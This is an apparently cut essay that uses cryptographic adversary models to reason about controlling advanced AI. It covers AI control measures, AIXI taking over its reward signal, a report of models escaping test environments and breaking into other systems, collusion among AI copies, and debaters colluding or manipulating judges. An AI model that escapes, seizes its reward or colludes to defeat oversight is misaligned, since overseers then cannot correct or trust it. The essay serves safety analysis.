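# Bounded and Unbounded Adversaries in Arguments about Controlling AI

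## What an adversary assumption is

An adversary assumption is a statement about the opponent a system has to withstand: what that opponent wants, and what it can and cannot do. Cryptographers and security engineers have to make one before they can call anything secure. People who argue about whether humans will be able to control advanced AI make one too, often without writing it down. Here is one claim from each field:

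- This cipher resists anyone who can do fewer than 2¹²⁸ operations.
- A smarter AI will get round any safeguard.

The first claim puts a number on the computation available to the opponent. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *security strength* as N bits if breaking it takes roughly 2ᴺ operations, and 128 bits is one of the standard levels. 2¹²⁸ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need more than ten trillion years to perform that many. An opponent with less computing power still has a tiny chance of guessing the key, which formal definitions of security allow for. The claim covers all opponents below the 2¹²⁸ limit, and only those, so anyone who finds a way to break the cipher in 2¹⁰⁰ operations has shown it to be wrong.

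The second claim is a paraphrase, but serious people hold something close to it. In August 2025 Matt Egan of CNN reported a speech by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, about technology companies' plans to keep AI systems submissive to humans. Hinton said the plans would fail because the systems will be much smarter than people: "They're going to have all sorts of ways to get around that." Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026) reports that a year later Hinton doubted that humans could keep control by outthinking such systems, and added that the future is very uncertain. Nobody should expect a specification from conference remarks, but these set no limit on what the AI can compute, reach or find out. Calling the AI smarter only compares it with people. This makes the claim different in kind from the one about the cipher, though it may still be true and there is a substantial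 argument for it.

### Adversary, threat model, countermeasure

An adversary is whoever or whatever a designer assumes is trying to make the system fail. Definitions differ on who or what can fill this role. NIST's *adversary* entry gives one definition that covers only people, groups, organisations and governments, and another that covers any entity working to defeat the protections around some information. A computer program could fit the second. Older writing uses "enemy" instead. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon explains that the word came from the military and that cryptographers apply it to anyone who might intercept a message.

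A threat model sets out what the adversary wants, what it can do, what it can reach and what it knows. The standard account for people who design internet protocols is Rescorla and Korver's *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (2003). In their account, a threat model identifies the threats that worry the designer and rules others out of scope. Some threats are excluded because almost any system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. Their own model of the internet assumes that the attacker controls nearly the whole network and can read, delete, alter or forge any message on it, but that the computers at either end have not been compromised. They write that protecting a conversation when the attacker already controls one of those computers is extraordinarily difficult, though a good protocol can reduce the damage.

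Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning systems adopted the same practice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, such as a photograph with faint changes that cause a classifier to misidentify the object. An attacker with no constraints could replace the photograph or flip bits in the stored model, and no defence against faint changes would matter. Researchers therefore set a limit, for instance that the attacker may change no pixel by more than a small amount ε. The limit also applies to people testing the defence. If they succeed by making larger changes, Carlini and colleagues say, they have learned something useful about the system but have not broken the defence, because its designers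 never claimed it would withstand such changes.

An attack's success rate means little without a description of the attacker. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models. Suppose one attacker planted a hidden trigger during a robot's training, and another can only put a misleading patch in front of its camera. Even if both attacks succeeded 60% of the time, the two rates would measure different risks.

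A countermeasure is any safeguard meant to stop the adversary or limit the harm it does. A countermeasure to one threat may do nothing about another, as a door lock protects against burglars but not fire. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) has writers of web standards work out threats and countermeasures together from the start of a project.

A bounded adversary can still be strong. In one of its attacker models, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which publishes standards for logging in to online services, gives attackers very broad capabilities and assumes they will use them. Because those capabilities are written down, a reader can check a design against them.

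### Where a limit can lie

An adversary can be weak in one respect and strong in another, so it helps to take the respects separately. Five recur.

The claim about the cipher concerns the adversary's computing power. Access is what the adversary can interact with. Rescorla and Korver sort network attacks by access: one attacker can read messages but not send any, another can send forged messages but never sees the replies, and a third can both read and send. Knowledge is what the adversary understands about the system and its defences. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a white-box attacker, who has the complete model, including its parameters, from a black-box attacker, who can at most query the model and see its outputs.

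An adversary assumption also covers how many attackers there are, or how many copies of one attacker, and who helps them. Numbers matter more for software than for human attackers because a program is easy to copy. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out that AI with only human abilities could achieve things no human has if enough copies ran fast enough. They also consider an AI system that recruits a malicious person to help copy it outside its developer's control.

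The last is time, together with the number of attempts. A login page that locks after five wrong passwords gives a guesser little chance. But Rescorla and Korver explain that a guesser who has recorded the scrambled exchange in which a user proved knowledge of the password can test dictionary words against the recording offline until one fits. The attacker, the computer and the word list are the same in both cases, but the login page limits the number of guesses only in the first.

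The description "unbounded" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the dimension. Shannon proved that a cipher can have perfect secrecy even against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. The result still depends on a limit on access, because it holds only if the enemy sees the enciphered message but does not have the key.

Three terms distinguish these cases. A bounded adversary has a stated limit on at least one of the five dimensions. A computationally unbounded adversary has unlimited computing power, but its access or numbers may still be limited, so Shannon's enemy is both computationally unbounded and bounded. An open-ended adversary has no stated limit of any kind. The AI in the second opening claim is open-ended as stated, although someone who makes the claim may have limits in mind and might supply them if asked.

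### The enemy knows the system

Knowledge is one dimension of an adversary assumption, and security engineers have long agreed to assume that the adversary has a lot of it. The custom goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire*, which lists six requirements for an army's cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

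Kerckhoffs was referring to secrecy of the apparatus: the tables, code books and machines. The key, a short piece of information that correspondents could memorize and change, did have to stay secret. His argument was more about logistics than spies, and he wrote that there was no need to imagine treacherous clerks. If a great many people in an army carry the apparatus, the enemy may capture it in any engagement involving one of them, and then every unit needs a new system. A lost key is much easier to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people who quote the second requirement tend to forget the third, which includes the ability to change the key.

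Kerckhoffs also had opponents who preferred a limit on time. They argued that orders in battle matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher need not hold out any longer. Kerckhoffs thought this was plausible at first sight but wrong. The limit was quite precise, but it did not fit the way armies used their ciphers. The commander of a besieged town may send the relieving army information that stays sensitive for much longer. Worse, once the enemy has worked out one message, it can immediately read every later message in the same key.

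Shannon put the principle into mathematical form, and cryptographers now call his version Shannon's maxim: the enemy knows the system. In his notation a cipher is a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, … Tₘ, one for each key. The sender picks a key i, applies Tᵢ to the message M and sends the result, E = TᵢM. The enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender picked. In a simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another, that leaves 26! possibilities, about 4 × 10²⁶. Even with that many keys, it is not a good cipher. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of enciphered English are normally enough to single out one solution. A family with only one member has no secrecy, however ingenious the transformation, because the enemy can reverse it.

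Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system in use but not the key, and he defended this assumption even though real enemies often do not know the system. If the enemy is unsure which of three ciphers is in use, the analyst can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key, and the mathematics stays the same. The assumption is also "pessimistic and hence safe", and it is realistic in the long run, since somebody will eventually find out the system. Shannon also valued it because it specifies exactly what the opponent knows.

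A commenter on *Extreme Security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two ways of choosing a password. Someone who picks the most memorable word missing from password crackers' lists is safe only while the crackers don't know the trick. Someone who picks 18 random hexadecimal characters can reveal the method, because an attacker who knows it still faces 16¹⁸ possibilities, about 4.7 × 10²¹. *Extreme Security* itself partly defends the first approach. It argues that assuming a fully informed attacker is impractical for some defenders, who do better by studying the opponents they actually have. High-frequency traders, for instance, sometimes leave a known weakness in place because fixing it would slow them by a millisecond.

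Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning, saying that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, provided that it is easy to replace if it leaks and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

An adversary also changes what counts as a good test. Judging the average case means estimating how often a system fails on ordinary inputs, while judging the worst case means identifying the most harmful thing that could happen within the threat model. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an adversary who searches for that input may need to find it only once.

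### When the AI is the adversary

So far the machine has been the thing under attack, but in arguments about controlling AI it is often the adversary. Shah and colleagues sort the risks from advanced AI partly by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, who might want help with a cyberattack, and in what they call misalignment it is the AI system. Some accidents have no adversary, as when an AI system running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They sort risks this way because the countermeasures differ, and they expect ordinary engineering practice, including testing, to deal with most accidents like the power-grid one.

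A misaligned model is an AI model that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. Shah and colleagues instead define misalignment by conduct, as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias that the model acquired in training and even a case in which training has led the model to treat a harmful action as good. The first definition is a little wider, since it applies to a model that has not yet done harm and may never get the chance.

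Neither definition requires malice. *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, illustrates this with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI chooses the actions that will bring it the most total reward, which it receives as a numerical signal. Hutter pictured people controlling the signal and using it to train the agent, as one trains a dog with biscuits. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, noticed that the agent would collect more reward by taking control of the signal from the people. The agent would be doing what the mathematics prescribes, and would act against the people and their safeguards only because they were in the way.

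Hinton makes a similar point in ordinary language. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports his view that an AI system could turn against people, with no bad actor involved, by pursuing subgoals it derives from the goal they gave it. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that some of their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems, the computer scientist Ben Goertzel told Egan that the models were "just trying to complete their goals". An observer can accept that explanation and still plan for such a model as an adversary, because the assumption concerns what the model might do to the safeguards, not whether it feels any hostility.

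The Arbital article qualifies the analogy with computer security. A cryptographer assumes that someone wants to break the cipher, but an AI system should not be an adversary at all if everything goes right, which the article calls a large "if". It still borrows the security engineer's habits, on the grounds that a powerful search for the best way to reach a goal will find flaws in a design much as an intelligent attacker would.

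An AI model also differs from Rescorla and Korver's attacker in its position. Their attacker is on the network, and they assume that the computers at each end are uncompromised. An AI model working inside a company's systems is more like a compromised computer at one end, a case they set aside as extraordinarily hard to defend against. Shah and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted insider, security engineers' term for an employee who has access to the building but whose loyalties are unknown.

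A control proposal is a plan to prevent serious harm from an AI system even if the system works against its overseers. Alignment, by contrast, is the attempt to give the system the right aims. The DeepMind plan includes both. Its first line of defence is training that should produce an aligned model. Its second, which researchers call AI control, should hold if that training has failed, and relies on measures such as monitoring what the model does and restricting what it can reach. Defenders therefore have to create and maintain some of the limits on this adversary, like the login page's lock after the fifth guess.

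Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches or exceeds 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. They do not require their approach to withstand arbitrarily capable systems, because they expect capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research. Gradual growth would leave room to test each step before the next. This limit on skill does not translate directly into a number of operations, copies or attempts.

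## How cryptography limits its adversary

The DeepMind plan limits its adversary's skill, whereas cryptographers limit an adversary's computing resources and access but not how clever it is. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, a widely used textbook by Katz and Lindell, gives the general form of its security definitions: a scheme is secure if no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break.

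Specifying what counts as a break is difficult because the obvious definitions of security are too weak. Katz and Lindell often ask students when an encryption scheme is secure, and the usual first answer is that nobody can find the key, but a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unscrambled would meet that definition. The next answer, that nobody can recover the message, would let a scheme reveal 90% of an employment contract, including the salary. Students then suggest that nobody should be able to work out any single character, but an eavesdropper might still learn whether the salary is above $100,000. Cryptographers settled on a stricter rule, that the enciphered message must not enable the adversary to compute any function of the original.

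### A security game

Cryptographers often write such definitions as a game between an attacker and a challenger, an imaginary referee who runs the system honestly. Take digital signatures. A software company signs an update with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the company signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The game goes like this:

1. The challenger generates a private key and a public key, and gives the attacker the public key.
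2. The attacker picks a message and the challenger signs it. The attacker can study the signature before picking another message, and may repeat this up to an agreed number of times.
3. The attacker produces a message and a signature.
4. The attacker wins if the signature passes the public check and the challenger never signed that message.

Naor uses signatures in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* to show that a definition has to specify both the attacker's access to the system and what counts as failure. The attacker gets the public key and signatures on messages of its choice, and a single forgery counts as failure, even on a meaningless message. Both choices favour the attacker, since few companies sign whatever a stranger sends them and a signature on a meaningless message may be worthless to a thief. But nobody can foresee every use of a signature scheme, and Katz and Lindell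 argue that a definition should be strong enough for all of them.

The game still needs a limit on the attacker's computing time, because without one the attacker always wins. It can take a new message and try every possible signature until one passes the check. If signatures are 160 bits long, as in one of Naor's examples, that takes at most 2¹⁶⁰ attempts. Even an attacker who makes a single guess has a minute chance of winning. The definition therefore includes two numbers, a time limit t and a probability ε (epsilon). The scheme is secure for those numbers if no attacker that runs for at most time t wins with probability greater than ε.

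An attacker can try repeatedly, so ε has to be very small. In Goldreich (2019), *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, a "negligible" probability is one so low that the event will almost certainly not happen even if someone repeats the experiment as often as feasible. Many theorists let t be any polynomial in the key length and require ε to shrink faster than one divided by any polynomial as keys get longer, instead of choosing particular values for t and ε. Naor regards the choice between the two approaches as a matter of style.

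### Trying every key

Trying every key, the crudest attack on a cipher, shows how t and ε are connected. A machine that tests 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try all 2¹²⁸ keys of a 128-bit cipher, though on average it would find the right one in half that time.

An attacker who gives up early has a proportionally smaller chance of finding the key. In one year the machine tests about 3.2 × 10²⁵ keys, which gives it roughly one chance in ten trillion. A million such machines running for a year would have about one chance in 11 million.

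These figures apply to only one strategy. An attacker who finds a shortcut needs fewer steps, so the calculation gives only an upper bound on the number of steps a sensible attacker would need. Anyone who says that the cipher has 128-bit security is claiming that there is no substantial shortcut, and counting keys cannot establish that.

### The factoring assumption

Naor's version of the factoring assumption is a fully stated claim about all possible shortcuts. Multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product seems much harder. The widely used RSA system depends on this difference.

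The assumption has three parameters: n, the length of each prime in bits, together with t and ε. The challenger picks a number N at random from all the products of two n-bit primes, p and q, and shows the attacker only N. The (n, t, ε) factoring assumption is that no algorithm A with a running time of at most t satisfies

Pr[A(N) = (p, q), where p · q = N] > ε.

The probability is taken over the choice of N and any random choices that A makes. If N = 3233, dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on finds a factor at the sixteenth prime, 53, and the other factor is 61. Both are 6-bit numbers, so n = 6, and the assumption is false for any useful t. In RSA-2048, a common version of RSA, n is 1,024, and dividing by primes in turn is infeasible. Mathematicians know much better methods, but no published method is close to practical at that size.

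Because N is random, the assumption can hold even if some products are easy to factor, as long as those products are rare. For instance, if p and q are very close together, a search that starts from the square root of N soon finds them. An algorithm that factored one product in a thousand within the time limit would refute the assumption for an ε of one in a million, and anybody could check its answers by multiplying. Naor grades assumptions by how easily someone could demonstrate that they are false.

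### A limit on cost, not ingenuity

The words "no algorithm" cover every program that finishes within time t, including those nobody has thought of. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) makes this explicit in its statement of the standard definition. The insecurity of a system is the highest probability of breaking it that any algorithm achieves using at most a given amount of resources. The definition therefore already accounts for the best possible attack within that limit.

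Under what Katz and Lindell call the "arbitrary adversary principle", a cryptographer may assume something about what the adversary can do, but nothing about how it will use those abilities. Goldreich's reason is that the adversary acts after the designer has finished and will look for attacks the designer did not envision. He concludes that the only justifiable assumptions about the adversary concern its computational abilities.

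Suppose that the factoring assumption is true for n = 1,024, t = 2¹⁰⁰ steps and ε = one in a million. A superintelligent program that tries to factor a random N is still running an algorithm, and the steps it spends thinking count towards its total. If that total stays below 2¹⁰⁰, the program has at most a one-in-a-million chance of success. Greater intelligence would help it choose a better algorithm, but the assumption already covers the best one, so a smarter program with the same step limit is still subject to the same bound.

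That conclusion depends on the assumption being true, and an ingenious adversary could show that it is false. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, points out that existing security definitions already cover AI adversaries that run efficiently. Zhang worries about the credibility of particular hardness assumptions, because AI may discover algorithms that human cryptanalysts missed. If a fast factoring algorithm exists, the assumption behind RSA is already false, and RSA users are safe only until somebody finds the algorithm.

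A security definition also limits the attacker's access, and a real attacker may have more. Katz and Lindell describe smart cards running encryption schemes that had sound security proofs. Attackers worked out the keys by measuring how much power the cards used as they ran, a kind of access the proofs did not cover.

### What a security proof delivers

Nobody can test a system against every algorithm, so cryptographers prove that a system is secure if some assumption holds. In Naor's formulation, such a proof shows that either the system is secure or the assumption is false. The usual method is a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on the system into a solution to the problem assumed to be hard.

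*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) gives the example of a signature scheme that can sign only strings of a fixed length, say 512 bits. To sign a longer message, the signer first applies a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, and then signs that string. Two different messages that hash to the same string are called a collision.

Suppose an attacker can forge signatures in the combined scheme. It asks for signatures on messages X₁, X₂ and so on, then produces a valid signature on a new message, X*. Either the hash of X* matches the hash of one of the earlier messages or it does not. If it matches, the attacker has found a collision. If it does not, the attacker has forged a signature in the original scheme, on a string that the signer never signed. Every forgery therefore breaks either the hash function or the original signature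 scheme, and the probabilities add up accordingly:

Pr[forgery in the combined scheme] ≤ Pr[collision] + Pr[forgery in the original scheme].

If the attacker succeeds 10% of the time, the reduction yields a collision-finder or a forger that succeeds at least 5% of the time, and neither takes much longer to run than the attacker.

Bernstein and Lange give figures for a method of authenticating messages built from AES, the standard cipher. They consider an attacker that can do 2¹⁰⁰ bit operations and see 2⁵⁰ blocks of output. If this attacker has an advantage of at most 2⁻²¹ in telling AES from a random rearrangement of its inputs, it has at most about one chance in a million (2⁻²⁰) of breaking the authentication method. Proofs of this kind are more complicated than assuming outright that a method is secure, but they let cryptanalysts concentrate on the cipher. Cryptanalysts cannot study each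 of the hundreds of protocols built on AES as closely as they have studied AES itself.

A proof adds little confidence if its assumption is nearly the same as its conclusion. Naor imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who announces a new signature scheme. When her colleague Bob asks what it relies on, Alice says that it uses a new function and a new hash, and that she assumes nobody who has seen many signatures can produce another. This is nearly the same as assuming that the scheme is secure. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, complained of a sharp increase in new assumptions, some hard to separate from the constructions that use them, and warned that most security proofs are only as good as the assumptions behind them.

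### The hardness is assumed

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or that AES has no shortcut. Naor wrote that cryptographers had to assume hardness because the theory of computation could not yet prove it, and this is still true in December 2026. A few schemes, such as the one-time pad, need no such assumption.

A proof that factoring or recovering cipher keys is hard would have to settle whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Given a list of 300 Facebook users, a computer can quickly check that they are all friends with one another, since there are only 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster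 than by trying all possible groups. If P equals NP, this problem has an efficient algorithm, and so do factoring and recovering cipher keys, although the algorithms might still be too slow to use.

Fortnow's post, dated 3 December 2026, treats whether P equals NP as an open question. He believes they are different but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine, because it would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails. A security definition covers every algorithm, which makes it strong but also makes it hard to prove that anything meets it.

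On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different. Whether they differ is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question, about circuits that only add and multiply. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers have thought of it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The proofs do not show that any cipher is secure.

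Goldreich explains that almost all of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard, on average, to reverse. If one-way functions exist, then P is different from NP, so proving that they exist is at least as hard as settling whether P and NP differ, and Goldreich thinks it is significantly harder. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases and easy in most others. A cipher is secure only if nearly all its randomly chosen keys are hard to find.

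The evidence for factoring in particular is weaker than its wide use might suggest. Barak (2017), in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, sees no strong evidence that factoring is hard. Peter Shor has already given an efficient algorithm for quantum computers, and there are ordinary methods that do far better than brute force. Barak sees no real justification for assuming that no efficient ordinary algorithm exists. What cryptographers have is a long record of failed attempts. Despite rumours, nobody had publicly demonstrated a break of RSA-2048 by 5 December 2026, according to Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*

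### When security depends on what people know

For one important kind of assumption, the claim that no algorithm exists is false. SHA-512, a common hash function, turns any message into 512 bits. There are about twice as many strings of up to 512 bits as there are possible hashes, so at least two of those strings must share a hash. A short program that prints both strings therefore exists. It doesn't need to search for them because its text already contains them, and together they take up at most 128 bytes, about the length of a sentence. Cryptography Engineering's *A footnote on collision-resistance* sketches this program but leaves out most of the digits because nobody knows them.

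As Rogaway observes, people who call such a function collision-resistant must therefore mean that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding a collision. This is a claim about human knowledge, and there is no obvious way to express it mathematically.

For any single published N, there is a short program that prints its factors. The factoring assumption avoids this problem because the challenger chooses N at random after the algorithm is fixed, and no short program can contain the factors of every possible N. Theorists have usually dealt with hash functions in a similar way, by defining a large family of functions and having the challenger pick one at random. Rogaway objects that this does not describe real hash functions. NIST published a single function, SHA-1, and never indicated that it was drawn at random from a family.

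Rogaway solves this by changing what the theorem claims. Traditionally, the claim is that if an efficient attack on the protocol exists, then so does an efficient collision-finder. For a fixed hash function this is trivially true, because the collision-finder exists anyway. Rogaway instead asks for an explicit recipe that turns an attack on the protocol into a collision. The recipe in the signature proof above is to run the forger, list the messages it submits for signing, and compare their hashes with the hash of the forged message. Anyone who knows how to forge signatures in the combined scheme therefore also knows how to find a collision or forge signatures in the original scheme. As long as nobody knows how to do either, the combined scheme's signatures are safe.

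This makes the guarantee usable, but it can now fail if a better algorithm is discovered. The obvious way to find a collision in SHA-512 is to hash random strings until two have the same hash, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ hashes. A person or an AI system that found a weakness in the function could do it with far fewer. This would not contradict any theorem about how much computation algorithms need, since a fast algorithm existed before anyone found it.

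Bernstein and Lange show that the difficulty goes beyond hash functions. The standard definition counts the steps needed to run an attack but not the steps needed to find it. They describe an attack on AES with 128-bit keys that uses enormous precomputed tables. Once the tables exist, finding a key takes on the order of 2⁸⁶ steps, or about two and a half years at 10¹⁸ steps a second, so AES falls far short of 128-bit security by the standard definition. In practice nobody can run the attack, because building the tables takes on the order of 2¹²⁸ steps, as many as trying every key. They stress that users have nothing to worry about and that the definition is at fault.

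One repair Bernstein and Lange recommend is to account for the difficulty of finding an attack. The definition would cover only those attacks that need few computing resources and that a second program, limited in both size and computing resources, could print. The second program represents whoever is looking for the attack. Bernstein and Lange argue that this is realistic because humans find the attacks, and humans are "rather small chips by cryptanalytic standards". They also consider the objection that many people working together make up quite a large chip. They conjecture in response that a small program could simulate a world in which intelligent life evolves and searches for attacks, so limiting the program's size would not exclude intelligent discoverers, though the search would still count toward the limit on computing resources.

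This repair counts ingenuity as computation, since it treats a more talented discoverer as another program with limited computing resources. It works for AES, where the tables are far too large for a small program to contain. Bernstein and Lange acknowledge that it does not work for SHA-512, because a 128-byte collision would fit inside almost any program. They think their definition makes sense only for hashes of around a megabyte or more. The collision resistance of SHA-512 therefore still depends on nobody having found a collision, and a sufficiently good discoverer could find one without attackers gaining any computing power.

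## Guarantees that hold against unlimited computing power

A clever enough discovery could undermine SHA-512, but some systems stay secure whatever algorithms anyone finds, because breaking them would take information the adversary does not have. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. It needs no hardness assumption, so it holds against a computationally unbounded adversary. It does require some other limit on the adversary, usually on what it can see or how many participants it controls.

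### One digit and ten keys

The one-time pad is the standard example. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a single digit, and they already share a secret key, a digit from 0 to 9 that they picked at random. Alice adds the key to her message and sends only the last digit of the sum. If the message is 4 and the key is 9, the sum is 13 and she sends 3. Bob subtracts the key, gets -6, and adds 10 because the result is negative, which recovers the 4.

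An eavesdropper who sees the 3 can quickly try all ten keys. Key 0 gives the message 3, key 1 gives 2, key 9 gives 4, and the ten keys give each possible message exactly once. Since all the keys were equally likely, an eavesdropper who thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance of a 4 has no reason to change that estimate. Trying every key works against an ordinary cipher because nearly all the wrong keys decrypt a long message to gibberish, but here every wrong key gives a valid digit.

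Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. A million-digit message therefore needs a million-digit key, which Alice and Bob must exchange in secret beforehand. They also cannot reuse the key, because if Alice encrypts two digits with the same key digit, an eavesdropper can subtract one encrypted digit from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the original digits.

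The pad doesn't protect the message against alteration either. Anyone who can change the 3 to a 4 in transit can make Bob read 5 instead of 4 without knowing the message. Alice and Bob can use some extra key to detect such changes, even if the adversary has unlimited computing power. In every version, though, the adversary must not see the key.

### Computing with cheaters

Secret keys can also protect a calculation whose participants do not trust each other. For instance, three hospitals might want to compute a joint statistic without showing one another their records.

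They can start by splitting each number into shares, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. To share the number 4, a hospital picks a random slope, say 5, and calculates 4 + 5x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The shares are 9, 3 and 8, one for each hospital. The hospital that holds the 3 learns nothing from it, because for each possible original number from 0 to 10, exactly one slope would have produced a 3. Any two hospitals can combine their shares to work out the line and recover the 4.

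To add two shared numbers, each hospital adds its own shares. Multiplication requires an honest majority. Multiplying two lines gives a parabola, which takes three points to determine, so guarding against one spying hospital requires three hospitals. The hospitals then exchange further messages to turn the parabola back into a line, so that the calculation can continue. In general, hiding a number from t conspirators requires a polynomial of degree t. The product of two such polynomials has degree 2t and takes 2t + 1 points to determine. The number of participants, n, must therefore be at least 2t + 1, so fewer than half of them may conspire.

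Any calculation can be built from additions and multiplications. In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, and separately Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård, proved that participants with a private channel between each pair can compute any function this way. An honest majority is enough if the dishonest participants follow the procedure and only pool what they see. If they also send false messages, they must make up fewer than a third of the participants. In 1989 Rabin and Ben-Or raised that limit back to one half by adding a broadcast channel and accepting a tiny chance of error.

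A minority of conspirators cannot defeat the scheme even with unlimited computing power, but a majority can defeat it with very little computing power. The guarantee depends on limiting how many participants might act together. Ten copies of one AI model count as ten conspirators if they share an aim that their developers would reject.

### Questioning an all-powerful liar

An interactive proof lets a *verifier*, who can do only efficient calculations and flip coins, check a claim made by a *prover*, who can compute anything and may be lying. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s, as did Babai in a slightly different form. If the claim is true, an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier. If the claim is false, no prover, however powerful, may convince the verifier with more than a small probability.

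The best-known example, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, concerns graphs, which are sets of numbered points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one can turn it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renumbering. It is less obvious how to show that they are *not* isomorphic, since 100 points have about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible renumberings and the claim is that none of them works. The prover can do it by passing a test:

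1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs, A or B.
2. The verifier renumbers the chosen graph's points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover replies with A or B.
4. If the reply is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim. Otherwise they play another round with a new coin flip.

Suppose A is a path, 1–2–3–4, and B is a star with lines from point 1 to each of the other three. They are not isomorphic, because only the star has a point with three lines, and renumbering the points doesn't change that. An honest prover therefore gives the right answer every time. The prover needs its computing power for large graphs, where the difference may be very hard to find.

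Now suppose that B is another path, 2–4–1–3, and the prover falsely claims that the graphs are not isomorphic. There are 24 ways to renumber four points, and applying them all to either A or B produces the same 12 paths, each exactly twice. If the prover receives 1–3–2–4, the verifier was just as likely to have made it from A as from B. Even a prover that knows everything about both graphs can therefore only guess the result of the verifier's coin flip. It has a 1/2 chance of being caught in each round, and its chance of surviving 20 rounds is 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

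The prover must not be able to see the coin, because a hidden camera would let it pass every round. Goldwasser and Sipser later showed how to redesign any interactive proof so that the verifier flips its coins in the open, but even then the prover must not know the results in advance. The guarantee also covers only the claim about the graphs and does not restrict what else the prover does.

In 1990 Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, worked out exactly which claims have interactive proofs, a result written IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check with such a proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. PSPACE contains all of NP, and also questions such as which player can force a win in the board game Hex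 on an enormous board. An efficient verifier could check a claim about which player can do so while exploring only a tiny part of the possible play.

The proof of IP = PSPACE turns the prover's claim into a series of statements about polynomials. The verifier tests each polynomial the prover sends by evaluating it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so if the verifier chooses from a billion values, a false polynomial matches the true one with probability at most one in ten million.

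### Proofs and arguments

Cryptographers call a procedure a *proof* only if it is sound against any prover, and an *argument* if it is sound only against provers with bounded computing power.

Many arguments save space by using a hash function. The prover writes out a very long proof, sends the verifier a short hash of it, and then reveals only the few passages that the verifier asks to see. The hash is meant to stop the prover from rewriting a passage after learning which one the verifier wants, but a prover who can find collisions can rewrite it anyway. Many of the "zero-knowledge proofs" that blockchains use are arguments in this sense. A developer who planned to question a superintelligent prover would need to know whether the procedure was a proof or an argument, because only an argument could fail if the prover discovered a better algorithm.

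Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei drew on this theory in 2018 when they proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each points out mistakes in the other's case. In an idealised version, with perfect debaters and an efficient algorithm as the judge, debate can settle any question in PSPACE. The opponent replaces the verifier's random questions by directing the judge to the weak step in a false argument. Debate therefore depends on assumptions that the graph test does not need. The debaters must not collude, because neither would then point out a falsehood that suits them both. The judge has to be right about the last disputed step, and a person may be mistaken or manipulated. The honest debater must also be able to find the winning reply with the computing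 power it really has, whereas IP = PSPACE assumes an honest prover with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps even if its opponent takes exponentially many. These designs apply to tasks that break down into steps a human could judge.

### Proofs about software

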